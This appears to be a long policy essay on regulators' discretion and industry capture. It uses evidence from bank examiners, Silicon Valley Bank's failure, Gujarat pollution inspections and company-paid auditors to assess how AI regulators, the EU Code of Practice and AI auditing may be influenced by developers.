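A firm under a vague duty has to guess where the authorities will draw the line, and two officials may read the same words and the same records and disagree. If that happens often, the outcome depends partly on which official the firm gets, and legal advice won't help much. Bank supervision is a good place to study how often officials disagree, because American examiners have spent decades applying one broad test, whether a bank is safe and sound, to thousands of banks, and they record each verdict as a number.

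To set a bank's CAMELS rating, examiners visit the bank, go through its loans, meet its managers and score it from 1 (best) to 5 on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. They then give an overall score on the same scale. A bank with an overall score of 1 or 2 has little to worry about. A worse score can raise its deposit insurance premiums and count against it when it applies to merge or open branches.

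### The same bank under two supervisors

Comparing strict and lenient regulators is difficult because American banks can choose between them. A bank may take its charter from the federal government or from a state, and some firms have switched to escape scrutiny. Countrywide Financial, a mortgage lender, moved to a different federal supervisor in 2007 after its existing supervisors began to question its property appraisals and some of its riskier loans. A regulator that appears more lenient than another may therefore just be supervising different banks.

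*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compares state and federal examinations of the same banks, using a 1994 law that Congress passed to reduce regulatory burden. Under the law, state and federal supervisors take turns examining most state-chartered banks, usually every 12 months, or every 18 months for smaller ones. The Federal Reserve examines banks that are members of the Federal Reserve System, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) examines the rest. Since the turns follow a fixed schedule, neither side should consistently find a bank in worse shape than the other does. The data cover about 45,000 examinations of 6,626 banks between 1996 and 2010.

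Federal examiners gave banks worse ratings than state examiners did. The average gap was just under a tenth of a point. Ratings seldom change, so even this gap is about a third of the standard deviation of a single bank's rating over time. Federal examiners made 62% of the 5,946 downgrades in the sample and 69% of the downgrades to 3 or worse, while state examiners made 55% of the upgrades. The average bank's rating therefore worsened at federal examinations and partly recovered at state ones.

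The gap appeared in all six components. It was widest for management, where examiners have the most room for judgement, and about half as wide for liquidity. This suggests that broader tests produce more disagreement. But federal examiners were also tougher on capital, which banks report as ratios, so the two sides disagreed even when they had numbers to look at.

When federal supervisors were in charge, banks reported more bad loans, held slightly more capital and made lower profits, although their lending grew at the same pace. Some of these changes began in the two quarters before the federal team arrived, apparently because banks were preparing for stricter supervision. The effects were small, but banks had only about a year to adjust before the supervisors changed again.

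Federal examiners may be tougher than state examiners without being more accurate, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for signs that state leniency did harm. The gap between federal and state ratings was wider in states where more banks failed, where banks had repaid less of their bailout money after the 2008 crisis, and where the FDIC sold troubled banks' assets at deeper discounts. A one-standard-deviation increase in the gap for an individual bank raised its chance of later becoming a "problem bank" by 40%. Agarwal and colleagues interpret the gap as a measure of delay, since a state upgrade can undo a federal warning while the bank's difficulties continue.

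Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. A poor local economy could cause both lenient supervision and bank failures. A "problem bank" is one that supervisors have rated 4 or 5, so their later ratings partly define the outcome that their earlier ratings are supposed to predict. Agarwal and colleagues point out that the ideal number of troubled banks is more than zero, because an economy needs some risk-taking.

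The introduction of the rotation offers a cleaner comparison. Before it, federal and state supervisors both oversaw these banks all the time. Once they began taking turns, the banks' ratings improved by 0.08 points relative to similar banks and savings institutions whose supervision had not changed. Halving the stricter supervisor's presence lowered costs but also made supervision more lenient overall.

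### Why state supervisors were softer

Agarwal and colleagues tested three explanations for the gap between federal and state ratings, which they call control, confusion and corruption. The evidence most strongly supported control, meaning that state officials want to protect local jobs and lending. The gap widened by around 50% when a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, and by around 20% with a fall of one standard deviation in house price growth. State supervisors were therefore most lenient in local downturns, when banks were most likely to need correcting.

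"Confusion" means that state supervisors lack the resources to spot problems at banks. States that spent more of their budget on training, or had more examiners with over five years' experience, gave ratings somewhat closer to the federal ones. The number of examiners per bank and the size of the budget relative to the banks' assets made no detectable difference. Inexperience was associated with leniency rather than with errors in both directions, presumably because an examiner who misses a problem can't mark a bank down for it.

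Agarwal and colleagues found no support for corruption, in which they included capture by the banks. But one of their main tests was how often examiners left for jobs in finance, which they also used to measure the examiners' quality.

State supervisors were also more lenient with larger banks, by about 30% for each standard deviation increase in size. All three explanations could account for this, because large banks pay higher fees to the state, employ and lend more, and are harder to understand.

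Individual examiners differ, as agencies do. *Weighted Noise* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024) used confidential supervisory records and the nearly random assignment of examiners to banks. It found that examiners treated even fairly objective matters as subjective, put nearly half the total weight on management quality, and disagreed about the weights even when they agreed on the underlying issues. Banks assigned a tougher examiner raised capital and cut lending for years. This effect is more serious than the one in the rotation study, where lending did not change.

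Even so, the examiners' ratings predicted a bank's later deterioration better than a simple model that used only hard data, so their judgement evidently captured something the accounts missed. Machine-learning models did better than the examiners at narrow forecasting tasks but did not reproduce their broader assessment. Agarwal, Morais and colleagues conclude that moderate limits on how examiners weigh the subjective parts of the ratings would make the ratings more accurate and reduce disagreement. These findings support limiting examiners' discretion rather than replacing it with a formula.

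### What supervisors saw at Silicon Valley Bank

Federal supervisors were tougher in the rotation study, but they can also be slow. Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, failed on 10 March 2023. Its main federal supervisor was the Federal Reserve. The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose, and depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in one day. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to an inspector general's report described by beSpacific, a legal research site.

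In April 2023, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its own conduct, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision. Barr's team blamed Silicon Valley Bank's directors and managers first. They also found that supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew, and had not done enough about the weaknesses they did identify.

Supervisors saw deficiencies in the bank's handling of interest-rate risk in their 2020, 2021 and 2022 examinations but did not issue a formal finding about it until November 2022. They planned to lower the relevant rating, but the bank failed before they had finished doing so. Late in 2021 they issued six findings about how the bank managed liquidity, yet continued to rate its liquidity as satisfactory. In the summer of 2022 they lowered its management rating and began drafting an informal agreement that would have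 committed the bank to improvements. Seven months later they had not delivered it. By then the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as its peers.

Part of the delay came from the bank's growth. Its assets tripled between 2019 and 2021, which moved it from the Federal Reserve's group for regional banks to the one for large banks. The move brought a new team and stricter requirements that took effect in stages. In 2018 and 2019, Congress and the Federal Reserve had also relaxed the requirements for banks of its size.

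As a further reason, Barr's team reported that staff had described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher burden of proof before criticising one. No written policy required this, but examiners had picked it up from internal discussions and from watching what happened to their colleagues. They had the legal power to act throughout, but went on gathering evidence while the bank's condition worsened.

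This part of the review is also the hardest to verify. In *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, bankregblog called such conclusions the most interesting and also "the most nebulous". Barr was describing a culture that had developed under a predecessor with different views on regulation, and it is hard to show that a bolder culture would have saved this bank. But the dates give his account some support, since examiners took more than two years to turn their observations about interest-rate risk into a finding.

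### Random inspections and chosen ones in India

The best evidence for discretion comes from factory inspections. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment run with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where pollution remained high despite strict limits on emissions. The researchers doubled the inspection rate for a randomly selected group of plants and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random too. If inspectors had been neglecting plants out of laziness or favouritism, the extra visits should have made a large difference.

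Compliance rose only slightly. Duflo and colleagues suspected that the extra visits were going to the wrong plants, and used records of 10,000 interactions between the regulator and the plants to model how both behave. When the regulator chose where to inspect, it concentrated on the plants it expected to be dirtiest. Half of all plants received less than one inspection a year, while the worst might receive ten. The regulator also reserved its costly penalties for extreme polluters, so a visit to an average plant had little effect.

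Suppose 5 plants in 100 pollute badly enough for the regulator to act. A random inspection has a 5% chance of finding one. If an inspector can narrow the search to 20 plants that include four of the five offenders, the chance rises to 20%. In simulations by Duflo and colleagues, inspections that the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This figure comes from a model, but the disappointing results of the random visits also suggest that targeted inspections work better.

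Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. Discretion therefore had a large benefit despite the regulator's poor information, and better information would have increased it.

The Indian officials had narrower discretion than bank examiners do. They decided where to inspect and whom to punish, but they did not have to decide what "clean" meant because the emission limits were numbers. The experiment is strong evidence for letting officials choose their targets, but it has little bearing on whether they should also decide what the law means.

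### How American agencies narrowed examiners' judgement

In 2025 and 2026 American bank regulators set out to restrict what examiners may criticise, through changes that differ in legal force. They began during 2025 by no longer examining banks for reputation risk, the risk that a bank's public image will suffer. The FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises nationally chartered banks, then put this change into a binding rule. They followed it with a regulation defining an "unsafe or unsound practice", which is a ground in federal law for ordering a bank to stop doing something or fining it.

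| Change | OCC and FDIC | Federal Reserve |
|---|---|---|
| No criticism of banks over reputation risk | Final rule, in effect since 9 June 2026 | Proposed rule of February 2026, open for comment until 27 April |
| Definition of "unsafe or unsound", with a threshold for formal criticism | Final rule, in effect since 2 November 2026 | Comparable standards, adopted through guidance |

The reputation rule covers any risk that could harm the public's view of a bank for reasons not clearly and directly tied to its financial condition, according to the law firm Goodwin's *FDIC and OCC Issue Final Rule Prohibiting Use of Reputation Risk* (2026). The two agencies reasoned that reputation risk had not helped them predict bank failures and had made examinations more subjective, according to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *OCC and FDIC Issue Reputational Risk Final Rule* (2026). They were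 also responding to complaints of "debanking", in which examiners supposedly pressed banks to drop lawful but unpopular customers. The Federal Reserve gave the same reason when it announced its own proposal in *Following earlier actions to remove reputation risk from its supervision of banks* (2026).

This limit seems reasonable, because an examiner who objects to a customer on grounds of reputation needs almost no evidence, and the bank has almost no way to answer. The main argument against the limit is that banks depend on confidence, as the run on Silicon Valley Bank showed. But those depositors were worried about the bank's finances, which examiners may still consider.

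The definition of "unsafe or unsound" is more contentious. Some courts had relied on a 1966 description that covered imprudent conduct whose "possible consequences" included abnormal risk or loss. The new rule from the OCC (2026) and FDIC still requires the conduct to depart from generally accepted standards of prudent operation. But the conduct must also have materially harmed the bank's financial condition, or be likely either to do so or to pose a material risk of loss to the deposit insurance fund. Examiners face a lower threshold for "matters requiring attention", the formal criticisms that a bank's board has to address. They need only show that material harm could reasonably be expected under foreseeable conditions, or that the bank has broken a banking law.

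Supporters told the agencies that a high share of examiners' criticisms concerned matters other than financial risk, and that bank staff were spending more and more time on them. One argued that examiners had been making policy privately, one bank at a time, when they should have used public rulemaking. Others expected a written definition to make supervision more consistent and give banks firmer grounds for appeal. *Bank Supervision*, an analysis by the centre-right think tank American Action Forum, welcomes the rule but warns that its success will depend on how the agencies implement it.

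Critics replied that once harm is likely, it may be too late to prevent, and that the rule would stop examiners from dealing with unlikely disasters. They noted that regulations had failed to keep up with banks' products before the 2008 crisis. Several said examiners should keep paying attention to policies and procedures, because weak controls can be an early sign of financial trouble. The agencies answered that this last claim did not match their experience, and that examiners could still raise such weaknesses as informal observations.

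Both sides can cite Silicon Valley Bank. The agencies maintain that the new threshold would have allowed examiners to act, because a sharp rise in interest rates was reasonably foreseeable throughout 2022. Supporters could add that the bank had dozens of open findings, but none on the risk that destroyed it until November. But the old, broader test also allowed examiners to act. If they held back because they thought they needed more proof, a rule that requires material harm will probably not make them act sooner.

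The rule also leaves much to judgement. Commenters asked the agencies to list what counts as prudent, to define "likely" as a probability of at least 51%, or to define "material" as a fixed loss of capital. The agencies refused each request. They said a required calculation would give a false sense of precision because it would rest on subjective assumptions. Examiners must instead give reasons based on "objective facts and sound reasoning". The agencies have narrowed the subjects that officials may act on, but two examiners can still disagree about whether harm is likely.

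### Supervising a handful of developers

Researchers could measure the inconsistency of bank supervisors only because they had 15 years of repeated examinations of thousands of banks. An AI regulator might oversee five developers, each with different models and its own safety framework. If it treated two of them differently, it would be hard to tell whether the companies or the officials were the cause, so disagreement among officials could go undetected.

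An office with five firms to watch can visit all of them, so it would gain little of the advantage that the Indian regulator got from choosing its targets. Officials would still have to choose which models, risks and claims to examine closely, and the developer holds most of the information they would need to choose well. This supports Schuett and colleagues' emphasis on access to information and on staff who can judge a safety case without outside help. Judging by the banking evidence, officials without enough experience will tend to be too lenient, and hiring more people may do little unless they are well trained.

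California's position resembles that of the state bank supervisors, because several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters there and the state benefits from their jobs and taxes. If its officials behave as bank supervisors did, they will be most lenient with the biggest companies, especially in a downturn. Enforcement by New York, Illinois or the EU could offset this, because a developer operating in all of these places has to satisfy the strictest regulator. However, governments may save effort by accepting one another's checks, as American bank supervisors did in the 1990s, which made supervision more lenient.

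The new American test for banks would work badly for AI because it is based on harm to the bank's own finances. The OCC and FDIC dropped a plan to apply the test to individual bankers for a similar reason: one person's misconduct, however serious, would rarely do material harm to a large bank. A very profitable AI developer could likewise release a model that endangered the public without putting its own finances at risk, so an AI regulator would have to judge harm to other people, which can't be read from a balance sheet.

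Timing may be the greatest difficulty. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors spent seven months on an informal agreement without delivering it, even though they could see the value of the bank's bonds falling. A developer can release several models in that time, and the evidence that one of them is dangerous may stay ambiguous until someone misuses it. Officials who wait until they are sure will usually be judging a model that the public already uses.

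## How discretion gives industry influence over the regulator

An official who can decide what a vague duty means can save a company a great deal of money. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries seek such favours much as they seek other worthwhile purchases, and that politicians supply them in return for votes and money. A small industry with a lot at stake will organise to get its way, but the public usually won't, because each person loses too little to notice. Stigler was writing about industries that used the state to keep competitors out. For example, America's Civil Aeronautics Board had approved no new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938.

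Respectable allies help industry influence the regulator. The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, pairs Stigler's theory with Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists", named after two groups that gained from bans on Sunday alcohol sales. The AI equivalent would be a large developer and a safety campaign that both want strict licensing, perhaps sincerely.

Stigler explained why an industry would want influence over its regulator, but had less to say about what happens inside the agency.

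### What the official knows and the legislature doesn't

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole filled this gap in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). Their model has a legislature, an agency and a regulated firm, such as an electricity company. The firm knows how cheaply it could operate, but the legislature doesn't, so it has to set terms generous enough to keep a high-cost firm in business, and a low-cost firm keeps the excess as profit. The agency investigates which kind of firm it is dealing with, and either finds proof that costs are low or learns nothing. It can't forge proof, but it can hide what it finds and report that it learned nothing, and the legislature can't tell when this happens.

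A low-cost firm therefore gains if the official keeps quiet, and it can share some of the gain. Bribes are illegal and risky, so it relies on roundabout rewards such as a job later on, and much of their value is lost along the way. Let G be the firm's gain from silence, k the share of its spending that reaches the official, and R what the official gets for reporting honestly. The firm can buy silence when

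k × G > R

Suppose leniency is worth 100 to the firm, and a fifth of whatever it spends reaches the official as future jobs or goodwill. The firm can then offer the official at most 20. If an honest report is worth 15 to the official, in promotion prospects and professional pride, the firm can buy leniency for a little over 75 and keep nearly 25.

The legislature can change any of the three numbers. It could raise R above 20 by rewarding officials who find problems. It could reduce k, for instance by making officials wait before they join a company they have regulated. If k fell from a fifth to a tenth, the firm could offer only 10. Or it could reduce G. With k still at a fifth, a firm with 70 at stake could offer only 14.

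Laffont and Tirole found that the threat of capture leads legislatures to reduce how much a firm can gain from a captured regulator. A firm that receives a fixed price keeps every dollar it saves, so it gains a lot if an official hides its low costs from the legislature. If the legislature instead reimburses most of the firm's costs, the firm gains much less from the official's silence, but it has little reason to become more efficient.

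Principles for AI safety resemble a fixed-price contract because a developer that finds a cheaper way to make risk acceptable keeps the saving. This is partly why Schuett and colleagues expect principles to encourage new methods. But principles also make an official's view of what is "acceptable" very valuable to the developer. A company that has to follow a set procedure gains less from a friendly official, and also less from finding a better method.

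In the working-paper version of *The politics of government decision-making*, Laffont and Tirole argue that influence doesn't simply go to the highest bidder. In their model, a group has more power when it benefits from the legislature's ignorance, because an official can sell it silence. A group that wants the facts to come out is asking for something the legislature already rewards officials for providing.

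In this model, the official has to hide evidence to help the firm, but a broad principle may make that unnecessary. Suppose a rule bans any AI model that scores above 60 on a test of biological weapons knowledge, and a model scores 70. An official who lets it through has to lose the result or lie about it. With a 10% chance of an exposure that would cost the official 100, the expected loss is 10. That reduces the value of the firm's offer from 20 to 10, less than the 15 for an honest report. Now suppose the law bans "unreasonable risk" instead. The official can report the score accurately and conclude that the developer's other safeguards make the risk reasonable. Discretion makes capture easier here because there is no lie to expose, so the offer is worth the full 20. Laffont and Tirole do not consider this case, but it follows from the same reasoning.

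### Influence without payment

Officials can also favour an industry without receiving anything from it. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) points out that policymakers who know they lack expertise seek it from people who have it, and in AI those people mostly work for the dominant technology companies. An incorruptible official who learns about a model only from its developer may still reach the conclusion the developer wants. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024), a former congressional staffer describes a hearing involving a cryptocurrency exchange that had hired former senior officials who had worked on preventing cybercrime. The former officials mixed useful information with points that suited the company, and the staffer had no easy way to separate the two.

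Officials may also come to share the industry's outlook, because they admire the people who run it or move in the same circles. Scholars call this cultural capture. One researcher told Wei and colleagues that politicians want to be close to "the cool tech CEO". The legal scholar James Kwak has described American financial regulators who identified with the banks they supervised, though none of Wei and colleagues' interviewees suggested that AI regulators identified with the industry to that extent.

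A remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. Making officials wait before they take industry jobs reduces the influence of money but doesn't improve the agency's knowledge of the models. Hiring engineers from AI companies does improve it, but they may bring the companies' assumptions with them. Schuett and colleagues suggest that some officials work permanently in developers' offices, which has the same drawback. Those officials would learn things they could not learn from reports, but they would also spend years in daily contact with the people they supervise.

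### When agreement with industry is capture

Officials sometimes agree with companies because the companies are right, so a decision that pleases the industry does not by itself prove capture. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a stricter test in their 2013 edited collection, *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. Anyone who alleges capture must say what the public interest required, in terms that others could challenge with evidence. They must also show that policy moved away from it towards what the industry wanted, and that the industry intended this and took steps that could plausibly have caused it.

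The bank supervisors who went easy on state-chartered banks probably would not count as captured. Agarwal and colleagues had some evidence that this leniency did harm, but the leniency was most consistent with a wish to protect local jobs and lending, which officials can have without the banks encouraging it. Carpenter and Moss also distinguish strong capture, where the public would be better off with no regulation at all, from weak capture, where the regulation still does some good.

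The test is hard to apply to AI because people disagree about what the public interest requires. Wei and colleagues' interviewees named 14 different goals for AI regulation. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but only a few people mentioned innovation, and one mentioned legal certainty. Whether a regulator serves the public by letting a company release a model early depends on which of these goals one prioritizes.

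### What researchers have found in AI policy

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly in the United States. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewees saw a list of possible channels of influence and said which mattered most.

| Channel of influence | Interviews (of 17) |
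|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, such as which risks officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy, including lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Funding or shaping academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| Social or technical status | 7 |
| Shaping media coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Direct payments to politicians ranked well below control over what people discuss and know. This suggests the exchange in Laffont and Tirole's model is only part of the problem, and perhaps the smaller part. Companies can set the agenda openly, for example by publishing a safety policy that legislators use as a template. Wei and colleagues point out that this isn't necessarily harmful.

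Most interviewees feared that capture would produce weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, as in Stigler's account, and one of them thought legal barriers hardly mattered when a training run costs a billion dollars. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) likewise observes that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep rivals out, and that groups other than industry could also sway a regulator.

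Most of the interviewees did not think American AI policy was captured at the time, though many worried about how much influence the industry had. The sample was small and not random. No government in the United States, Britain or the EU was yet enforcing rules on general-purpose AI, so the study offers considerable evidence about how companies influence legislation but very little about how they influence its application. One think-tank expert expected the movement of people between government and industry to approach the scale seen in the defence sector once a company's survival could depend on how an agency read a single line of law.

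*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) found 249 instances of 27 "capture mechanisms" in 100 news articles. Birhane and colleagues say this number does not measure how much capture there is. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles taken from a collection that researchers had put together, but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters articles found through a systematic search. Two people coded each article independently, and for 35 articles they did not agree on a single mechanism until they had discussed it. The mechanisms also include governments "adopting industry framing", a form of agreement with industry that Carpenter and Moss would not accept on its own as proof of capture.

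### Who was in the room for the Code of Practice

The best-documented case is the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can use to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Most of the documentation comes from two campaign groups that oppose corporate lobbying, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. They relied partly on anonymous insiders but also obtained confidential lobbying papers.

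According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations to take part in drafting the EU's AI code of practice. It invited the companies that build the models to separate workshops with the experts leading the drafting. Fifteen of these companies, nearly half, were American. The other 350 or so organisations submitted questions through an online tool, voted for each other's questions and responded to speakers with emojis. Insiders said they never received the minutes of the company workshops. Civil society groups got a workshop only after the third draft, when officials told them only minor changes were still possible. Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* adds that leading American companies had one-to-one meetings and exclusive access to the latest text.

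The European Commission denied favouring anyone. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that all participants had the same opportunity to take part "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). This is hard to reconcile with workshops held only for model developers. Google, by contrast, complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. They did, but the developers had more access.

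The workshops are easier to defend than Regnier's description of them. Developers know which measures are practicable, and the AI Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society. Signing the Code was also voluntary, so the drafters needed the companies to accept it. One civil society representative told the campaigners that the Code would be "a joke" if the companies did not sign. Meta had threatened not to sign, and the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* does not list it as a signatory.

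Some changes to the text followed the companies' requests closely. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical words, for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to move from the compulsory list of risks to the optional one, and the third draft made that change. On copyright, a ban on infringing uses of a model became a duty to "make reasonable efforts" to reduce the risk of infringing output.

On Carpenter and Moss's test, the evidence of industry intent and action is strong, and the text clearly moved towards what the companies wanted. It is less clear that they caused this, because the American government was also pressing the Commission to loosen the Code, and the Commission had its own plans to simplify regulation. It is also unclear whether the public lost out, since someone who thinks the Code should concentrate on catastrophic risks might welcome a shorter compulsory list. The copyright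 change is more troubling for anyone worried about discretion, because it replaced something close to a rule with a principle, giving the companies an opportunity to influence what "reasonable efforts" means.

The AI Office also paid consultancies to help run the process. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) describes a complaint to the European Ombudsman in which the two campaign groups objected to the use of Wavestone and Intellera. Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, the year the drafting began, and Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells AI services. Insiders said that the contractors prepared meetings and reviewed or summarised participants' written comments. This work is modest, but whoever summarises hundreds of comments has some control over which ones the drafters notice. Wavestone declined to tell the campaigners what it had done,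 citing its customers' privacy. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told them that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be politically problematic.

### Moving between companies and government

The most cited case of an official moving to industry is Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who was known in office as a critic of the technology industry. He then joined the French AI company Mistral and, according to two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees, lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted the company. In Washington, a senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. Birhane and colleagues counted ten reports of such moves in the 100 articles they analysed,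 six of them from the United States.

Public AI institutes and AI companies hire from the same small group of people. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute in 2024, and Geoffrey Irving went from Google DeepMind to Britain's institute. Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, later joined Anthropic. These moves do not show that anyone was lenient. The hires from industry probably brought knowledge the institutes could not have found elsewhere, and the institutes had no power to punish companies. An enforcement agency that recruited in the same way would have to worry more about where its staff expected to work next.

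Some people hold industry and government posts at the same time. In June 2026 the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of the German industrial company Siemens, as its envoy for industrial AI. Forty-one members of the European Parliament asked how the Commission would prevent "undue influence by one industrial actor" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions*). The Commission replied that the post was unpaid and that Snabe's Siemens role posed no conflict. Snabe agreed to suspend his roles on the advisory boards of Google Cloud and the AI company C3.ai. The Commission also told Agence Europe that it had made arrangements for his return to industry (*European Commission says it has put "robust safeguards" in place*, 2026).

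Campaigners were not satisfied and pointed to Snabe's seats on the boards of an investment fund and a company that supplies power to data centres (Engelbrecht-Bogdanov, *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*, 2026). The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in September, but it concerns the Commission's failure to answer the campaigners' letter (MLex, *Unanswered query over EU industrial AI envoy's impartiality draws in ombudsman*, 2026). Snabe's job as envoy is to promote the use of AI, not to enforce the AI Act, so the case is better evidence of the Commission's ties to industry than of lenient enforcement.

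### Auditors whom the company chooses and pays

Governments can ask outside auditors to check what officials lack the time or skill to check themselves. But if the company chooses and pays the auditor, it can reward leniency directly through the fee. The fee is legal and reaches the auditor in full, so k in the earlier example is close to one. A strict auditor may not get next year's contract.

Duflo and colleagues tested this in Gujarat alongside their experiment on inspections, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*. The state required heavily polluting plants to commission a yearly audit, and the plants hired their own auditors. The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and left one under the existing system. For the other, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent engineers to repeat some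 of their measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

Under the existing system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, when the true figure was 59%. Many of the reported readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as within the limit when it was actually over. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the system mattered more than the auditors' character. Plants audited under the new system also reduced their pollution, and the worst polluters reduced it most. Most of the changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the repeat measurements.

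American AI policy now also relies on auditors hired by the companies themselves. On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This timetable implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments signed with President Trump on 29 September. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?*.) The companies are to hire their auditors a month before the 31 January 2027 deadline for minimum standards for their internal controls.

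An outside auditor with good access may still find things that a company has missed or would prefer to ignore, and these companies have reputations to protect. But if they choose and pay their auditors and nobody repeats the work, they will copy the part of the Gujarat system that failed. A government institute could rerun a random sample of the tests, much as the engineers did. That would catch an auditor who misreported a test score. It would help much less with an auditor who was too generous in judging whether safeguards were "adequate", because there is no true reading to compare with that opinion, and even honest bank examiners disagreed about such things.

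### Do fixed rules escape industry influence?

Industry can also capture a rule by influencing the people who write it. Wei and colleagues heard that companies had tried to weaken the EU's AI Act by raising its compute threshold, which would have exempted more models, and by widening an exemption for open-source software. Technical standards are even more exposed to this influence, since much of the work requires engineers and time. Civil society organisations make up only 9% of the members of the committee writing European AI standards, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025). A badly chosen threshold also stays in force until someone amends it, whereas a new official can start reading a principle more strictly right away.

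The big technology companies also have plenty of money for this work. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million to influence EU technology regulation in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*.

Industry can influence rules as well as discretionary decisions, but influence over drafting usually leaves more evidence, and this is the better argument against discretion. Campaigners could show what happened to the Code because they could compare successive drafts with the companies' papers. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll back of digital rights* uses the same method on the Commission's later proposals to loosen EU digital laws. A member of the European Parliament noticed that the Code seemed to excuse companies, in some circumstances, from recording the energy used to develop a model, although the AI Act requires it. The European Ombudsman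 opened an inquiry after the Commission said it could judge the Code only as a whole.

Even so, outsiders cannot always see the drafting. The campaigners needed leaked papers to spot the identical wording. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought companies might have the most influence before a first draft exists, when officials are still deciding what the problem is.

Industry's influence over how rules are applied is hardest to see when the regulator takes no action. If an official accepts a weak safety framework after a private meeting, there may be no decision to publish and nobody with a reason to appeal. Because there are so few developers, the kind of pattern found in the bank supervisors' records may never appear in the regulator's. It would help if the regulator published its reasons, because outsiders could compare how it treated each company.

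The Code's signatories have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help apply it consistently. Its members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the news service MLex. The fourth meeting, in July 2026, covered safety and copyright measures, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*. The AI Office needs to hear from the companies that have to carry out the measures. The Commission publishes the taskforce's membership and rules of procedure, but outsiders will find it much harder to tell whether the taskforce's discussions change what the AI Office accepts as a "reasonable effort".

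## Fair notice, review and other legal limits on discretion

If the AI Office and the companies on its taskforce agree that two weeks of testing is a "reasonable effort", a developer that never signed the Code may learn this only when the Office accuses it of doing too little. Even if two weeks is sensible and nobody has captured the regulator, the developer can object that the state is punishing it under a law it had no chance to know.

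This objection comes from the rule of law, the idea that known law should bind officials as well as citizens. People need notice of what the law forbids so that they can plan. Officials should treat like cases alike, so that a company's treatment doesn't depend on its connections in government. They should give reasons for their decisions so that the company can point out mistakes and others know what to expect. Someone independent should be able to overturn those decisions, because officials who judge the limits of their own power have little reason to respect those limits. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in 1964 that a government whose commands are secret, retroactive or unintelligible has failed to make law at all.

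Fair notice, equal treatment, reasoned decisions and judicial review are all harder to provide under a broad duty. Companies learn late what the duty requires, and with so few developers to compare, unequal treatment is hard to prove. An official can call a company's safeguards "inadequate", which repeats the statute without explaining the decision. A judge reviewing that decision has few standards to apply, and may defer to the official or substitute the court's own opinion.

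### Vague, changed or selective

Companies that complain about unfair enforcement often combine three separate complaints. Suppose a law requires "adequate" testing, and a developer releases a model in March after two weeks of testing. If nobody could have told the developer in March whether two weeks was enough, the duty is vague. If the regulator had accepted two weeks, then began requiring four in June and fined the developer for the March release, it changed the meaning of the duty after the conduct. If three developers all tested for two weeks and the regulator fined only the one whose chief executive had criticised it, the enforcement is selective.

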